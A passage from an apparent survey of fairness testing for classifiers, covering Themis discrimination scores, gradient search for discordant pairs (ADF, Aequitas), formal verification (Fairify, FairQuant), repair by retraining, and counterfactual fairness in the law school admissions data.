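| Decision tree with modified questions, for sex | 36.55% | 38.40% | 0.52% | 11.27% |
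| Decision tree with modified questions, for race | 2.28% | 1.78% | 5.84% | 5.80% |
| Naive Bayes with altered data, for sex | 2.43% | 2.91% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Naive Bayes with altered data, for race | 0.08% | 0.08% | 35.20% | 34.50% |
| Decision tree with altered data, for sex | 0.21% | 0.26% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Decision tree with altered data, for race | 0.12% | 0.13% | 4.64% | 4.94% |
| Standard naive Bayes | 0.74% | 0.85% | 0.26% | 0.32% |
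| Standard decision tree | 0.11% | 0.05% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Standard logistic regression | 0.02% | 2.80% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| Standard support vector machine | <0.01% | 0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |

The third row contains the paper's best-known result. This tree's questions are chosen to separate high earners from low earners without separating men from women. It nearly equalised the two groups' rates, but changing sex still changed its prediction for 11.27% of inputs. If the estimates are accurate, one sex had the advantage in about 5.9% of cases and the other in about 5.4%, so the differences nearly cancelled. The 11% are combinations of field values that Themis generated, not people in the census, although Galhotra and colleagues call them "individuals".

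The same tree has a causal score of 38.40% on race, compared with 0.05% for the standard tree. A method that makes the tree avoid questions related to sex may lead it to use more questions about race. The naive Bayes classifier protected for race shows the opposite pattern, scoring 34.50% on sex. Each comparison uses only one trained model of each kind, so it is weak evidence about how often this happens, but it is a good reason to test attributes the designers didn't try to protect.

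Galhotra and colleagues also concluded that the standard classifiers typically discriminated less than those built to be fair, except for logistic regression. This conclusion applies only to the fields they changed. Adult also has a relationship field, which records whether someone is a husband or a wife. The standard logistic regression scored under 0.01% for sex, but its prediction changed for 14.8% of inputs when Themis changed that field. On German Credit, no classifier had a causal score above 4% for sex, but the naive Bayes classifier with altered data scored 7.6% for age.

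### Estimates that break the proof

Seven of the published group scores are larger than the matching causal scores, which the proof rules out for exact values. The largest excess is 1.7 points, for sex in the logistic regression protected for race. Sampling error probably explains these results. It tends to inflate the group score because the score is the difference between the largest and smallest of several noisy rates, and noise tends to widen that gap.

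The logistic regressions also suggest how large the error is. An ordinary logistic regression adds a fixed amount for each race and compares the total with a cut-off. All else being equal, the race with the largest amount therefore gets a favourable prediction whenever any other race does. Differences between races can't cancel out across individuals, so the exact group and causal scores must be equal. However, the published race scores for the standard logistic regression are 0.02% (group) and 2.80% (causal). The paper also gives the modified tree's causal score on race as 38.40% in one place and 36.6% in another.

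Errors of two or three points are unsurprising if the margin of error was five points, although the paper states 99% confidence and a 0.05 margin only for a later experiment. Errors of this size make the ranking of the low-scoring classifiers unreliable, but they are too small to explain the tree's gap of almost 11 points between its two scores on sex.

### Changing several attributes together

Themis can also change several attributes at once. For the tree protected for sex, the causal score was 11.2% for sex, 36.1% for marital status and 36.6% for race. Changing any or all of the three changed the prediction for 77.2% of inputs. Galhotra and colleagues took this as a sign that a program can look fair on sex overall but discriminate heavily within smaller groups, such as married Black women, but the joint score isn't enough to show that. The three separate scores add up to 83.9%, so the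 joint score could simply count everyone whose prediction changes when at least one attribute alone is changed.

A joint score is never lower than the score for any of its parts. If changing race alone reverses a decision, a tester allowed to alter both race and sex can still make that change. Themis can therefore prune its search by skipping tests whose results follow from earlier ones. To find every set of attributes with a score of at least 75%, it tests single attributes first, then pairs, then larger sets. Once a set reaches 75%, every larger set that contains it must too. A program with 13 fields has 8,191 possible sets, and if one field reaches 75% on its own, the 4,095 larger sets that contain it need no testing.

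Pruning cut the number of tests by an average factor of 148 for causal scores and 2,849 for group scores, but a few very large reductions dominate those averages. For causal scores, the geometric mean, which gives extremes less weight, was 26.4, and for some classifiers the reduction was only a factor of 1.2. Pruning helps most when a program discriminates heavily, because Themis then reaches the threshold with small sets of attributes.

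Large sets also need careful reading because a single version of a person with a different result is enough to count. Adult lists about forty countries of birth and five races, so each invented person has roughly 200 versions. The paper's highest score, 98.1%, is for changing country and race in the standard decision tree, but it is hard to reconcile with the tree's other results. If changing both fields changes the prediction, then changing them one at a time must change it in at least one of the two steps. Race alone scored 0.05%, so in almost all cases changing country would have to change the prediction for at least one of the five races. Country alone would then score nearly 20% or more, yet it is missing from the paper's list of single attributes that score at least 5% for this tree.

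### Causal discrimination as a Lipschitz condition

A score of zero is equivalent to individual fairness under a simple metric. Let the distance d(x, y) be 0 if two people differ in nothing except the chosen attributes, and 1 otherwise. The Lipschitz condition, D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y), always holds for people at distance 1, because D is the total variation distance and can't exceed 1. At distance 0, it holds only if their outputs are identical. So a program satisfies the condition exactly when changing the chosen attributes never changes its output.

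With this metric, the regulator doesn't have to decide how much an extra $1,000 of income matters, but the metric ignores almost every comparison between real people. Rule B passes because Mara and Joan live in different postcodes and are therefore 1 apart. The causal score adds a count of how many inputs break the yes-or-no condition.

Verma and Rubin (2018), in *Fairness Definitions Explained*, used this metric in a small experiment. They trained an ordinary logistic regression on 90% of the German Credit data and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times. The data appeared to contain no single women, so they compared married and divorced men with married and divorced women. They then copied each applicant with the sex switched, and the predicted credit class changed for 8.8% of applicants.

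That share is surprisingly large, given how little weight the model put on sex. The coefficient for married or divorced women was −0.08, compared with −0.04 for married men and −0.14 for divorced men. Moving a woman to either male category changes her predicted probability of good credit by at most about 1.5 percentage points, so only applicants extremely close to the cut-off should have changed class. The direction of the change depends on which male category is used, because the model scores married men slightly higher than these women and divorced men slightly lower.

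Other tests of the same model gave different results. It predicted good credit for 81% of the men and 75% of the women. Verma and Rubin also report that 72% of the men and 65% of the women in the data actually had good credit. After they controlled for loan amount, credit history, employment and age, the predicted rates were 46% for men and 49% for women, slightly favoring women.

Verma and Rubin then removed sex from the model's inputs and repeated the paired test. No prediction changed, and they inferred that no other feature served as a proxy for sex. That inference is mistaken because any model that doesn't take sex as an input passes this test.

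They also tried a metric based on age, dividing the difference in years by 56, the largest age gap in the data. They compared each applicant with otherwise identical copies of different ages and checked whether the predicted probabilities differed by more than the distance between applicant and copy. At five years, the distance was 0.09, and no predictions differed by more than that. At 25 years, the distance was 0.45, and the predictions for 6.7% of applicants differed by more than that.

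### Errors in the data and impossible people

The German Credit results have a more basic problem. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, single men share a code with women who are not single, so sex can't be recovered. The people whom Verma and Rubin took for married and divorced women may include many single men. The same error affects the German Credit scores from Themis, which still measure whether a model responds to the coded field, but not whether it responds to sex. The loans also date from 1973 to 1975.

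Adult does record sex, but *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, calls its prediction task contrived. The task is to predict which census respondents earned more than $50,000, which no bank or employer was trying to do. The survey also notes that a model's accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to that threshold. None of the twenty classifiers made decisions about anyone, so the Themis results are best read as evidence about training methods and tests.

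Even with correct data, changing one field can produce a person who could not exist. A married man in the Adult dataset has the relationship "husband", so changing only his sex creates a female husband. Choosing every field at random produces less realistic combinations, and a survey also called *Fairness Testing* (2022) gives the example of a loan to a 10-year-old. The training data contains no such people, so a classifier's outputs for them may be arbitrary and may never affect anyone.

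Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, checked how often changing sex alone gives a misleading result. They took 100 tests of the kind Themis generates for Adult, adjusted related fields by hand where necessary, and compared the predictions again. Changing sex alone had wrongly signalled discrimination in 20.4% of the tests they judged harmless, and had missed it in 27.5% of those they judged discriminatory. In one false alarm, a male cleaner who worked 80 hours a week was no longer predicted to have a high income when his sex was changed to female but his relationship was left as "husband". Changing "husband" to "wife" as well restored the high-income prediction.

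These error rates depend on what the researchers consider a realistic counterpart, and people disagree about that. When Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to construct female counterparts for a man, some thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife, and some thought a change of birth country made the two people too different to compare. Adjusting more fields also changes the question from whether the model uses sex to whether it treats a plausible woman the same way it treats a plausible man.

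One partial remedy is to ban certain combinations, such as marriage below a certain age, as *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) suggests. Such rules remove absurd applicants but don't make the remaining ones typical. *Latent Imitator* (2023) instead aims to generate applicants whose features vary and correlate as they do in the original data.

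*FlipTest* (Black, Yeom and Fredrikson, 2019) proposed matching women with men instead of just changing the sex field. The method pairs each woman with a realistic man, keeping the total difference within pairs as small as possible, and then looks for pairs with different decisions. Black and colleagues illustrated it with a hiring model that uses only hair length and work experience, so changing the sex field would have no effect. The women the model rejected had much less experience than the matched men it hired. Different decisions within a pair therefore can't prove that sex was the cause, and Black and colleagues treat them as a reason to investigate further.

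Fairness testing still usually compares pairs of inputs that differ in one field, according to *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025). Many newer tools search for failures instead of sampling at random, so they find more failures but can't estimate how common they are.

### Scores for a realistic population

Galhotra and colleagues acknowledged that changing one field but not those correlated with it can create unrepresentative inputs. To address this, they proposed the "apparent" discrimination score, which applies the group or causal score to a chosen subset of inputs, such as applications resembling those a bank receives. Suppose a program rejects Black applicants whose savings are in the lowest of ten bands and accepts everyone else. Uniform sampling gives a causal score of 10%. The apparent causal score is 60% at a bank where 60% of applicants fall in that band, and zero at a private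 bank where none do.

The apparent group score can also detect effects that both ordinary scores miss. Themis normally chooses race and postcode independently, so Rule B would score zero on both the group and the causal test. The racial gap appears only in a population where race and postcode are correlated. Galhotra and colleagues cite Amazon's free same-day delivery in 2016 as a real example. It excluded minority neighbourhoods even though the software did not explicitly consider race.

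The accuracy of an apparent score depends on the population the user supplies, so Themis doesn't attach a confidence level to it. The original paper didn't evaluate apparent scores. Their formal definition is awkward to apply because it requires both versions of an applicant to belong to the chosen subset. Few real customers match another customer in everything but race, so a causal score computed strictly from a bank's records would be close to zero for almost any program.

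Testers usually limit unrealistic inputs by starting with real records, though an altered copy may still be unrealistic, such as a woman listed as a husband. Verma and Rubin started with real applicants, and *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) checks its trained classifiers by changing the sensitive feature of each person in the test data. Galhotra and colleagues warned that restricting the inputs can hide discrimination. A bank that tests only applications like those of its present customers could miss discrimination against different applicants it attracts later.

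## Neural networks searched for unequal pairs, and proofs that none exist

Random testing can also miss rare discrimination. Suppose changing an applicant's sex reverses a model's decision for one input in 100,000. Testing 1,000 random inputs, as Themis might, gives about a 1% chance of finding such an input.

These failures, however, cluster near the classifier's cut-off. If changing an applicant's sex moves the score by 0.02, the decision can change only if the score started within 0.02 of the cut-off. Inputs that score exactly at the cut-off form the decision boundary. A tester who searches near this boundary should find more discordant pairs, which are matched inputs that receive different decisions.

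### Moving a real record towards the boundary

Researchers have mostly developed this kind of search for neural networks, which pass a person's details through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and usually replaces a negative total with zero. Anyone who has the weights can calculate the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input rises. The gradient shows which changes to an application would bring its score closer to the cut-off.

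*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes ADF, a gradient-based tool first presented in 2020. One example starts with a real man's record from the Adult census data. The network makes the same income prediction whether the record says male or female, so ADF calculates the gradient for both versions. It looks for fields where the same move, up or down, pushes both versions towards the opposite prediction, and changes each by one step.

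In this case ADF changes five fields, including the man's working week, which rises from 40 hours to 41. It makes the same changes to both versions, so they still differ only in sex. But their scores were unequal to begin with, and only one version has now crossed the boundary, so the network predicts a high income for one and not for the other. If the first step had failed, ADF would have continued for up to ten rounds.

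ADF then searches nearby for more pairs. To keep the two predictions as they are, it is now more likely to choose fields that have little influence on them. It moves the man's working week back to 40 hours, and the predictions still differ, so this counts as a second discordant pair. ADF makes up to 1,000 such attempts around each pair from the first phase.

A step of one can change a field's value by much more than one. The man's native country was missing from the data, which used the code 100 for missing values. ADF lowered the code to 99, which was out of range, and then replaced it with 39, the highest valid code, which assigned him a country. A record can be unrealistic even when every field is within its range, and *Latent Imitator* criticises ADF and similar tools for not guaranteeing realistic records.

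### How many pairs the search finds

Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with Aequitas, a successor to Themis that first tries random inputs and then searches near those whose decisions change with the protected attribute. Its first phase is therefore a reasonable stand-in for random testing. The table gives the share of first-phase starting points that produced a discordant pair, out of 1,000 for census data and 600 for credit data. The last column comes from a separate random sample of inputs to the same networks.

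| Data and attribute | Aequitas, random phase | ADF, first phase | Separate random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, sex | 3.7% | 33.4% | 3.1% |
| Census, race | 9.5% | 45.6% | 9.8% |
| Census, age | 10.1% | 65.8% | 10.9% |
| Credit, sex | 7.8% | 75.2% | 7.7% |
| Credit, age | 29.2% | 99.0% | 27.9% |

For sex in the census data, ADF succeeded from nine times as many starting points as random testing. After both phases, it had found 47,644 discordant inputs, compared with 2,930 for Aequitas. Much of that difference arose because each success in the first phase led to another 1,000 attempts in the second. Of the distinct inputs each tool tried, 18% were discordant for ADF and 9% for Aequitas. ADF took 79 seconds to find 1,000 discordant inputs and Aequitas took 158, so ADF was about twice as fast.

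The table also shows why search results can't estimate how common discrimination is. The random phase of Aequitas roughly matches the separate random sample, as expected. ADF's figures are far higher because it moves each record towards the decision boundary and stops when it finds a discordant pair. It turned 99% of the credit records into discordant pairs for age, although only 28% of random inputs were discordant. A longer search would find more pairs even if the network's fairness hadn't changed.

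Random inputs also do not represent real applicants. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, tested the same networks on real records and random inputs. In a network that predicts reoffending from the COMPAS data, changing age altered the prediction for 45% of real records but only 11% of random inputs. In a network that predicts which bank customers will open a term deposit, changing age altered the prediction for 1.1% of real records and 6.7% of random inputs.

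The pairs are still useful for debugging because together they can show where the network responds to the attribute. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which builds on gradient methods like ADF, reports discordant pairs inside the programmer's editor. These methods need the network's weights, so an outside auditor with access only to its decisions would need a tool like Aequitas.

Some unequal pairs also matter more than others. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) sorts a network's scores into 20 equal bands and counts how many bands a person can reach when only the protected attributes change. In about four of the 2,245 cases found in one census network, a person could reach 19 of the 20 bands, so those attributes alone could move them from a very low predicted chance of a high income to a very high one. A developer could start with these extreme cases.

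### Asking a solver for a proof

A search can't prove that no discordant pair exists, however long it runs. Formal verification can sometimes settle the question mathematically. The verifier makes two copies of the network and requires their inputs to match in everything except the protected attribute. A solver, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities, then searches for a case in which the outputs differ. It finds a pair, proves that there is none, or runs out of time. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes this method.

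The main difficulty is that each unit can be on or off, depending on whether its total is positive, and the solver may have to consider both cases. Ten units have 1,024 combinations, and 100 have about 10³⁰. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) reports that a standard solver, given 30 hours per network, settled one of 25 small networks trained on census, credit and bank-marketing data.

Biswas and Rajan's own tool, also called Fairify, divides the possible inputs into boxes, such as people aged 80 to 89 who work 51 to 60 hours a week. Within a box, many units can never switch on, so Fairify removes them and gives the solver a smaller network. In one census example, this removed 86% of the units. Fairify settled 19 of the 25 networks within 30 minutes each, and three more with an hour and smaller boxes.

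Fairify settled all 22 by finding a discordant pair. One pair shows that a network discriminates, but the solver has to clear every box to show that it doesn't. *Correct-By-Construction* points out that Fairify proved none of the 25 networks fair. It came close with one credit network, where it cleared 199 of 201 boxes and found pairs in the other two. For 11 of the 12 census networks, it got through less than 1% of the 16,000 boxes in half an hour. The pairs can also describe unlikely people, such as an 89-year-old who works 59 hours a week in one published example.

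Instead of using the exact solver, *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) calculates ranges that contain the network's possible outputs. The paper illustrates the method with a toy hiring network that takes an interview score from 1 to 5, the applicant's sex and up to five years of experience, and hires anyone whose output is above zero. For applicants with interview scores of 4 or 5, the women's outputs lie between 1.49 and 2.65 and the men's between 1.0 and 2.36. Both ranges are above zero, so the network hires all these applicants whatever their sex. This one calculation rules out unequal treatment in 12 of the 30 possible pairs.

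For lower interview scores the ranges extend below zero, so FairQuant splits the group and tries again. It next proves that the network does not discriminate among applicants who score 3. The network does discriminate among the rest. For example, it hires a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience but rejects a man with the same record. The calculated ranges are never too narrow, so a proof based on them is sound, but they can be too wide, which leaves some inputs undecided.

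FairQuant found discordant pairs in all 32 networks tested, usually within seconds and always within about eight minutes. It also calculates a lower bound on the share of inputs for which changing the attribute has no effect. The table compares its results with Fairify's on four of the networks.

| Network | Hidden units | Fairify: time | Fairify: proved fair | FairQuant: time | FairQuant: proved fair |
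|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, age | 10 | 4 minutes | 99.0% | 0.3 seconds | 99.7% |
| Bank marketing, age | 80 | 30 minutes | 10.0% | 5 seconds | 94.2% |
| Census, sex | 128 | 33 minutes | 0% | 4 minutes | 19.1% |
| COMPAS, race | 10,000 | Out of memory | 0% | 101 seconds | 97.6% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because the COMPAS networks take only six inputs. For all seven, dividing the number of discordant cases by the share of inputs proved unfair gives about 625, which suggests an input space so small that a tester could probably have run the network on every possible input. FairQuant left 81% of the input space undecided for the census network, which has far fewer units but takes 13 inputs.

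In another credit network, FairQuant proved 58% of the more than 435 trillion possible inputs fair and found 25,963 discordant cases. It left nearly all of the remaining 42% undecided, so the share of inputs that discriminate could be anywhere from almost zero to 42%.

Akash and colleagues returned to exact solving with a different kind of solver, one for problems that mix on-or-off choices with ordinary quantities. It found more pairs than Fairify on 17 of 20 networks, which had between 10 and 318 units. On one census network, it found the first pair in 0.3 seconds, compared with 139 for Fairify. They also report certifying two bank-marketing networks as fair, but their own results list pairs that Fairify found in both. They ignore score differences of up to 0.05, but the pairs Fairify found in one of the networks spread over about five bands of that width, so that certificate, at least,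 looks mistaken.

### Why no method is fast for every model

Better tools can't remove the difficulty entirely. In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) considered a regulator who must certify a bank's loan system. The regulator may designate some variables, such as salary, as "allowed", which means the bank can use them even if they correlate with sex. The system is fair if changing any possible applicant's sensitive attributes, while the allowed variables stay fixed, never changes the decision. They proved that deciding whether a system is fair in this sense is co-NP-complete.

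Unfairness is easy to confirm once someone has found an example, because the regulator only has to run the system on both versions of the applicant. Establishing fairness is as hard as the hardest problems whose counterexamples are easy to check. One of these is deciding whether a logical formula is true for every combination of its variables' values. Given any formula about an applicant's yes-or-no answers, a system could approve every man but approve a woman only if the formula is true of her answers. That system is fair exactly when the formula is always true.

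A fast general test of fairness would therefore be a fast general test of formulas. No such test can exist unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The result holds even if there is only one sensitive attribute and it has two values.

Chockler and Halpern nevertheless expect the problem to be manageable, because a regulator can check the people who actually apply. A system with 1,000 yes-or-no inputs has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible applicants, but no bank will see more than a tiny fraction of them. If the sensitive attributes have 100 combinations of values, checking 10,000 real applicants takes at most a million runs of the system. This works well for investigating a complaint or auditing past decisions, but it is an ordinary paired test rather than a proof, so it doesn't guarantee anything about the next applicant.

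Even a complete proof covers only the inputs as the model's owner defines them. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, a bank gets permission to convert salaries into its own units, then sets the last digit to 0 or 1 according to the applicant's sex. A salary of 87,325 becomes 87,320 or 87,321. The system could then base every decision on sex and still pass a test that changes only the separate sex field. To detect this, a regulator would have to check how the bank calculates salary.

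### Retraining on the pairs, and what it costs

Developers can add discordant pairs to the training data and retrain the network. Zhang and colleagues did this with a random 5% of the cases ADF had found. In the census network, the share of random inputs whose prediction changed with sex fell from 3.1% to 1.7%, and the share for age fell from 10.9% to 2.3%. Across their census, credit and bank networks, the average reduction was 57%.

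Ma and colleagues measured how repairing a network to reduce discrimination affects its accuracy, across nine combinations of data set and attribute. Before repair, changing the attribute altered the prediction for an average of 10.6% of real records. A method called GRFT, which trains the network to give both members of a discordant pair similar outputs, cut this to 3.0% but reduced accuracy by an average of 3.3 percentage points, and by almost 11 points for age in the COMPAS data. A simpler method retrains the network on copies of ordinary records with the attribute changed and the correct answer kept. This cut the rate to 4.1% and reduced accuracy by 1.8 points, but made discrimination worse in three of the nine cases.

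Their own method, ProF, combines repair with proof. For each of 100 chosen records, it calculates a range that covers the network's outputs for every version of that person. It then adjusts the network until each range lies entirely on one side of the cut-off, which guarantees that all versions of the same person receive the same decision. The guarantee covers only those 100 people, but the rate of unequal treatment across all real records also fell to 0.4%. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.3 points.

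Repairs meant to narrow gaps between groups can be less predictable. In *Adaptive Fairness Improvement Based on Causality Analysis*, Zhang and Sun (2022) tested nine such methods in 90 combinations of method, data set and attribute. The gap widened in 18 of the combinations, and one method cut accuracy on the COMPAS data by 35%.

*Correct-By-Construction* proposes guaranteeing fairness throughout training. Training starts with a network that a verifier can easily prove fair, often because its weights are close to zero and it has learned nothing yet. Each update preserves that fairness with the help of randomised response, a technique that sometimes replaces a true answer with a random one. The finished network therefore needs no separate proof.

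A developer who only wants a causal discrimination score of zero could withhold the attribute from the model. Retraining makes more sense when there is a lawful reason to use the attribute, as there sometimes is for age in credit scoring, or when the definition of fairness also covers people who differ slightly in other ways. Biswas and Rajan tested such definitions, for example by treating people as similar even if their ages differ by a few years.

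This kind of rule leads to the same chains of similar people as the Lipschitz condition when it applies to every possible input. If men and women whose working weeks differ by an hour or less must get the same decision, the network can't use working hours at all.

### Text and larger models

Zhang and colleagues extended ADF to small networks that label online comments as toxic. The tool swaps a sensitive word, such as the name of a country, and replaces other words with supposed synonyms. In 1,000 Wikipedia comments that contained such a word, swapping the country alone changed one network's label for 31, and the search turned another 131 into pairs with different labels. The synonyms aren't always close. In one comment, the tool replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", so the new pair tested a different statement from the commenter's.

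Biswas and Rajan's approach relies on dividing a short list of fields into boxes, and they expect models trained on text or images to need a different one. Large language models have billions of parameters and accept almost any text. Testers can collect discordant pairs from them, but none of these verifiers comes close to proving that such a model has no discordant pairs.

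## Law school admissions and the effects of race on other features

Even a proof that a network has no discordant pairs does not cover the effects of race on other features, such as test scores. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defined fairness in a way that accounts for those effects. The definition requires a causal model, and much of the later debate is about where that model should come from.

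### Causal models and the three steps

A causal model describes how each recorded feature comes about. It has observed variables, such as race, income and test scores. It also has background variables, such as talent or luck, which are usually unrecorded and aren't caused by any observed variable. Each observed variable has an equation that calculates its value from its causes. Researchers often draw the model as a graph, with an arrow from each cause to its effect and no loops.

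The equations run in only one direction, so if nationality affects income, changing a person's nationality in the model changes her income, but changing her income does not change her nationality. To set a variable to a chosen value, the researcher replaces its equation with that value and recalculates whatever the variable affects.

Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, give the example of a tax authority that predicts fraud from income, measured from 0 to 1. They assume that income = 0.5 + 0.2N + U, where N is 1 for local people and 0 for immigrants, and U covers everything else that affects income. Bob is local and has an income of 0.9. To find out what his income would have been as an immigrant, a tester follows three steps from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

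1. Infer the background factors. Since 0.9 = 0.5 + 0.2 + U, Bob's U is 0.2.
2. Set the attribute to its other value, N = 0, and keep U at 0.2.
3. Recompute everything the attribute causes. Bob's income becomes 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.7.

The tester then runs the fraud model on both incomes. If the model gives a 20% chance of fraud at 0.9, counterfactual fairness requires it to give 20% at 0.7 as well. The result depends on the assumed equation. If being local added 0.3 to income instead of 0.2, Bob's U would be 0.1 and his income as an immigrant would be 0.6.

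Kusner and colleagues' definition requires, for every person and every output y, that

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

Here Ŷ is the model's output, A is the protected attribute and X is the other features. The arrow means that the tester has set A to that value and recomputed its effects. Both sides start from the same real person, with features x and attribute a. The definition uses probabilities because the data often leave U uncertain. For example, a test score is compatible with several levels of knowledge.

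The simplest way to meet the requirement is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly. These can include background factors inferred in the first step.

### A conflict between the two tests

Suppose an applicant's test score, X, depends on her preparation, U, and on whether she belongs to a disadvantaged group, A. A is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, and X = U − 10A, so membership lowers the score by 10 points. An applicant in the group with U = 60 scores 50. The table shows how two predictors treat her.

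| Predictor | Actual applicant (A = 1, X = 50) | Only A changed (A = 0, X = 50) | A and its effects changed (A = 0, X = 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| X + 10A | 60 | 50 | 60 |

The first predictor ignores A, so it passes the paired test and its causal discrimination score is zero at any cut-off. But its output changes by 10 in the counterfactual, where changing A also changes the features that A affects. The second predictor always equals U, so it is counterfactually fair, but its output changes by 10 when only A changes.

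The second predictor uses the protected attribute A as an input. If A were race, the US credit rule would normally forbid a lender from using it. A developer who must withhold race may therefore be unable to satisfy counterfactual fairness, and satisfying it may legally count as treating people differently by race.

Kusner and colleagues used a car insurance example to prove a general version of this. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and prefer red cars. People of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. In this case, removing race from the inputs creates unfairness, because an insurer that prices policies by car colour alone will overcharge people of that race. If the relationships are linear, a regression that includes both colour and race subtracts the part of the colour preference that comes from race, and what remains measures aggression.

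However, an ordinary regression that includes race will still fail the counterfactual test if race also affects the outcome being predicted, because the regression will learn that effect.

### The law school study

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. The survey records each student's race, sex, earlier grade-point average (GPA), score on the law school entrance exam (LSAT) and first-year average grade. They imagined a school that wants to predict applicants' first-year grades without bias from race or sex, and compared four predictors.

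The "Full" model uses GPA, LSAT score, race and sex, while the "Unaware" model uses only GPA and LSAT score. The researchers believed that race and sex affect both GPA and LSAT score, so a fair model could not use either directly. They built two other models that infer background factors instead.

"Fair K" assumes that a student's race, sex and unrecorded knowledge, K, all affect her GPA, LSAT score and first-year grades. It also assumes that K has the same distribution in every group. A statistical program estimates each student's K from the data, and the predictor uses only that estimate.

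"Fair Add" assumes that race and sex each add a fixed amount to a student's scores. It predicts GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone and keeps the difference between the actual and predicted scores. If the regression predicts a GPA of 3.1 for Black women and one Black woman has 3.4, the 0.3 difference counts in her favor.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) later repeated the comparison in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. The table gives both sets of results as root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of a mistake and gives large mistakes extra weight.

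| Predictor | Inputs | Error, Kusner and colleagues | Error, Rosenblatt and Witter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 | 0.881 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 | 0.933 |
| Fair K | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Fair Add | Leftover GPA and LSAT | 0.918 | 0.908 |

In the original study, the error was 2.4% higher for Unaware than for Full, 5.2% higher for Fair Add and 6.4% higher for Fair K. Some of this increase is intended, because both causal models assume that race affects the recorded first-year grades, and a predictor that removes this effect should match those grades less closely. Neither study reports the error from predicting the average grade for everyone, so it is hard to tell how much useful information the fair predictors keep. Fair Add was more accurate than Unaware in the rerun, so the order of these two predictors is uncertain.

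Kusner and colleagues then checked whether the Full and Unaware models were counterfactually fair. They assumed the knowledge model was true, used it to generate data for students with their real race or sex and with it changed, and compared the predictions. Changing race shifted both models' predictions, though Unaware was closer to fair. Changing sex made little difference because, in the fitted model, sex had almost no effect on GPA or LSAT scores.

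This check can't show that the knowledge model is right, because it assumes the model is right. Kusner and colleagues defend the approach on the grounds that researchers usually study a causal method by seeing how it performs when its assumptions hold. But "knowledge" is only a name for whatever, apart from race and sex, raises all three scores. In a second example, on police stops in New York, they called the background factor "criminality" and did not claim a solid theoretical basis for that model.

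### Which effects of race should count

The original definition counts every effect of the protected attribute as unfair, including effects that many people would accept. The usual example is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. The university admitted a smaller share of women than of men, but women had applied to more competitive departments. After researchers accounted for choice of department, women did slightly better than men.

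Suppose, for example, that one university department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women apply to the first, and the rest apply to the second, the university admits 52 men and 28 women. A typical woman would probably have applied to the first department if she had been a man, so the admissions fail the counterfactual test.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) call department choice a resolving variable if we accept sex's influence on it as non-discriminatory. They describe a sceptic, who objects to every causal path from sex to the decision unless it passes through a resolving variable, and someone with a more benevolent view, who accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy. They define a proxy as a feature that the protected attribute affects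 and that should not influence the decision.

A decision-maker can sometimes cancel a proxy's effect. Suppose living in postcode 101 lowers an applicant's test score by 5 points because the schools there have less money. A law school that regards postcode as a proxy can add 5 points to the scores of applicants from 101. In general, if a one-unit increase in the proxy P changes a feature X by β, a predictor based on X − βP removes the effect. This predictor needs the postcode to make the correction, so it would fail a paired test that changed only the postcode.

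Finding β is the difficult part. The average score in postcode 101 may also be low because more Black families live there and racism lowers their scores in other ways, so comparing the averages of two postcodes would mix these effects.

Kusner and colleagues offer a similar variation of their own definition, in which the tester specifies which causal paths are unfair and allows effects along the others. In their Berkeley example, they treat the choice of course as the applicant's own, regardless of the cultural background that shaped it. Someone who thinks universities discouraged women from certain departments would disagree. A causal graph can show which arrow they disagree about, but it can't settle the dispute.

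### Different causal models, different verdicts

People who agree on which paths are fair may still disagree about which paths exist, and Kilbertus and colleagues proved that the recorded data can't always settle the question. They describe two imaginary worlds. In the first, the attribute A affects a feature X₁, which affects the outcome, and the best predictor is X₁. In the second, A affects the outcome, which affects another feature, X₂, and the best predictor is X₂ + A. In both worlds, X₁ equals X₂ + A and the recorded data have the same distribution. If X₁ is a resolving variable, only the second world's predictor discriminates, but no statistical analysis of the data can show which world they came from.

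Causes outside the model create a similar problem. Suppose the average scores of two racial groups differ by 10 points. Race might cause the entire gap, as in X = U − 10A. Or it might cause only 5 points, while the other 5 come from a regional difference in schooling that race does not cause but that affects one group more. The predictor X + 10A is fair in the first case, but in the second its output changes by 5 points when race and its effects change.

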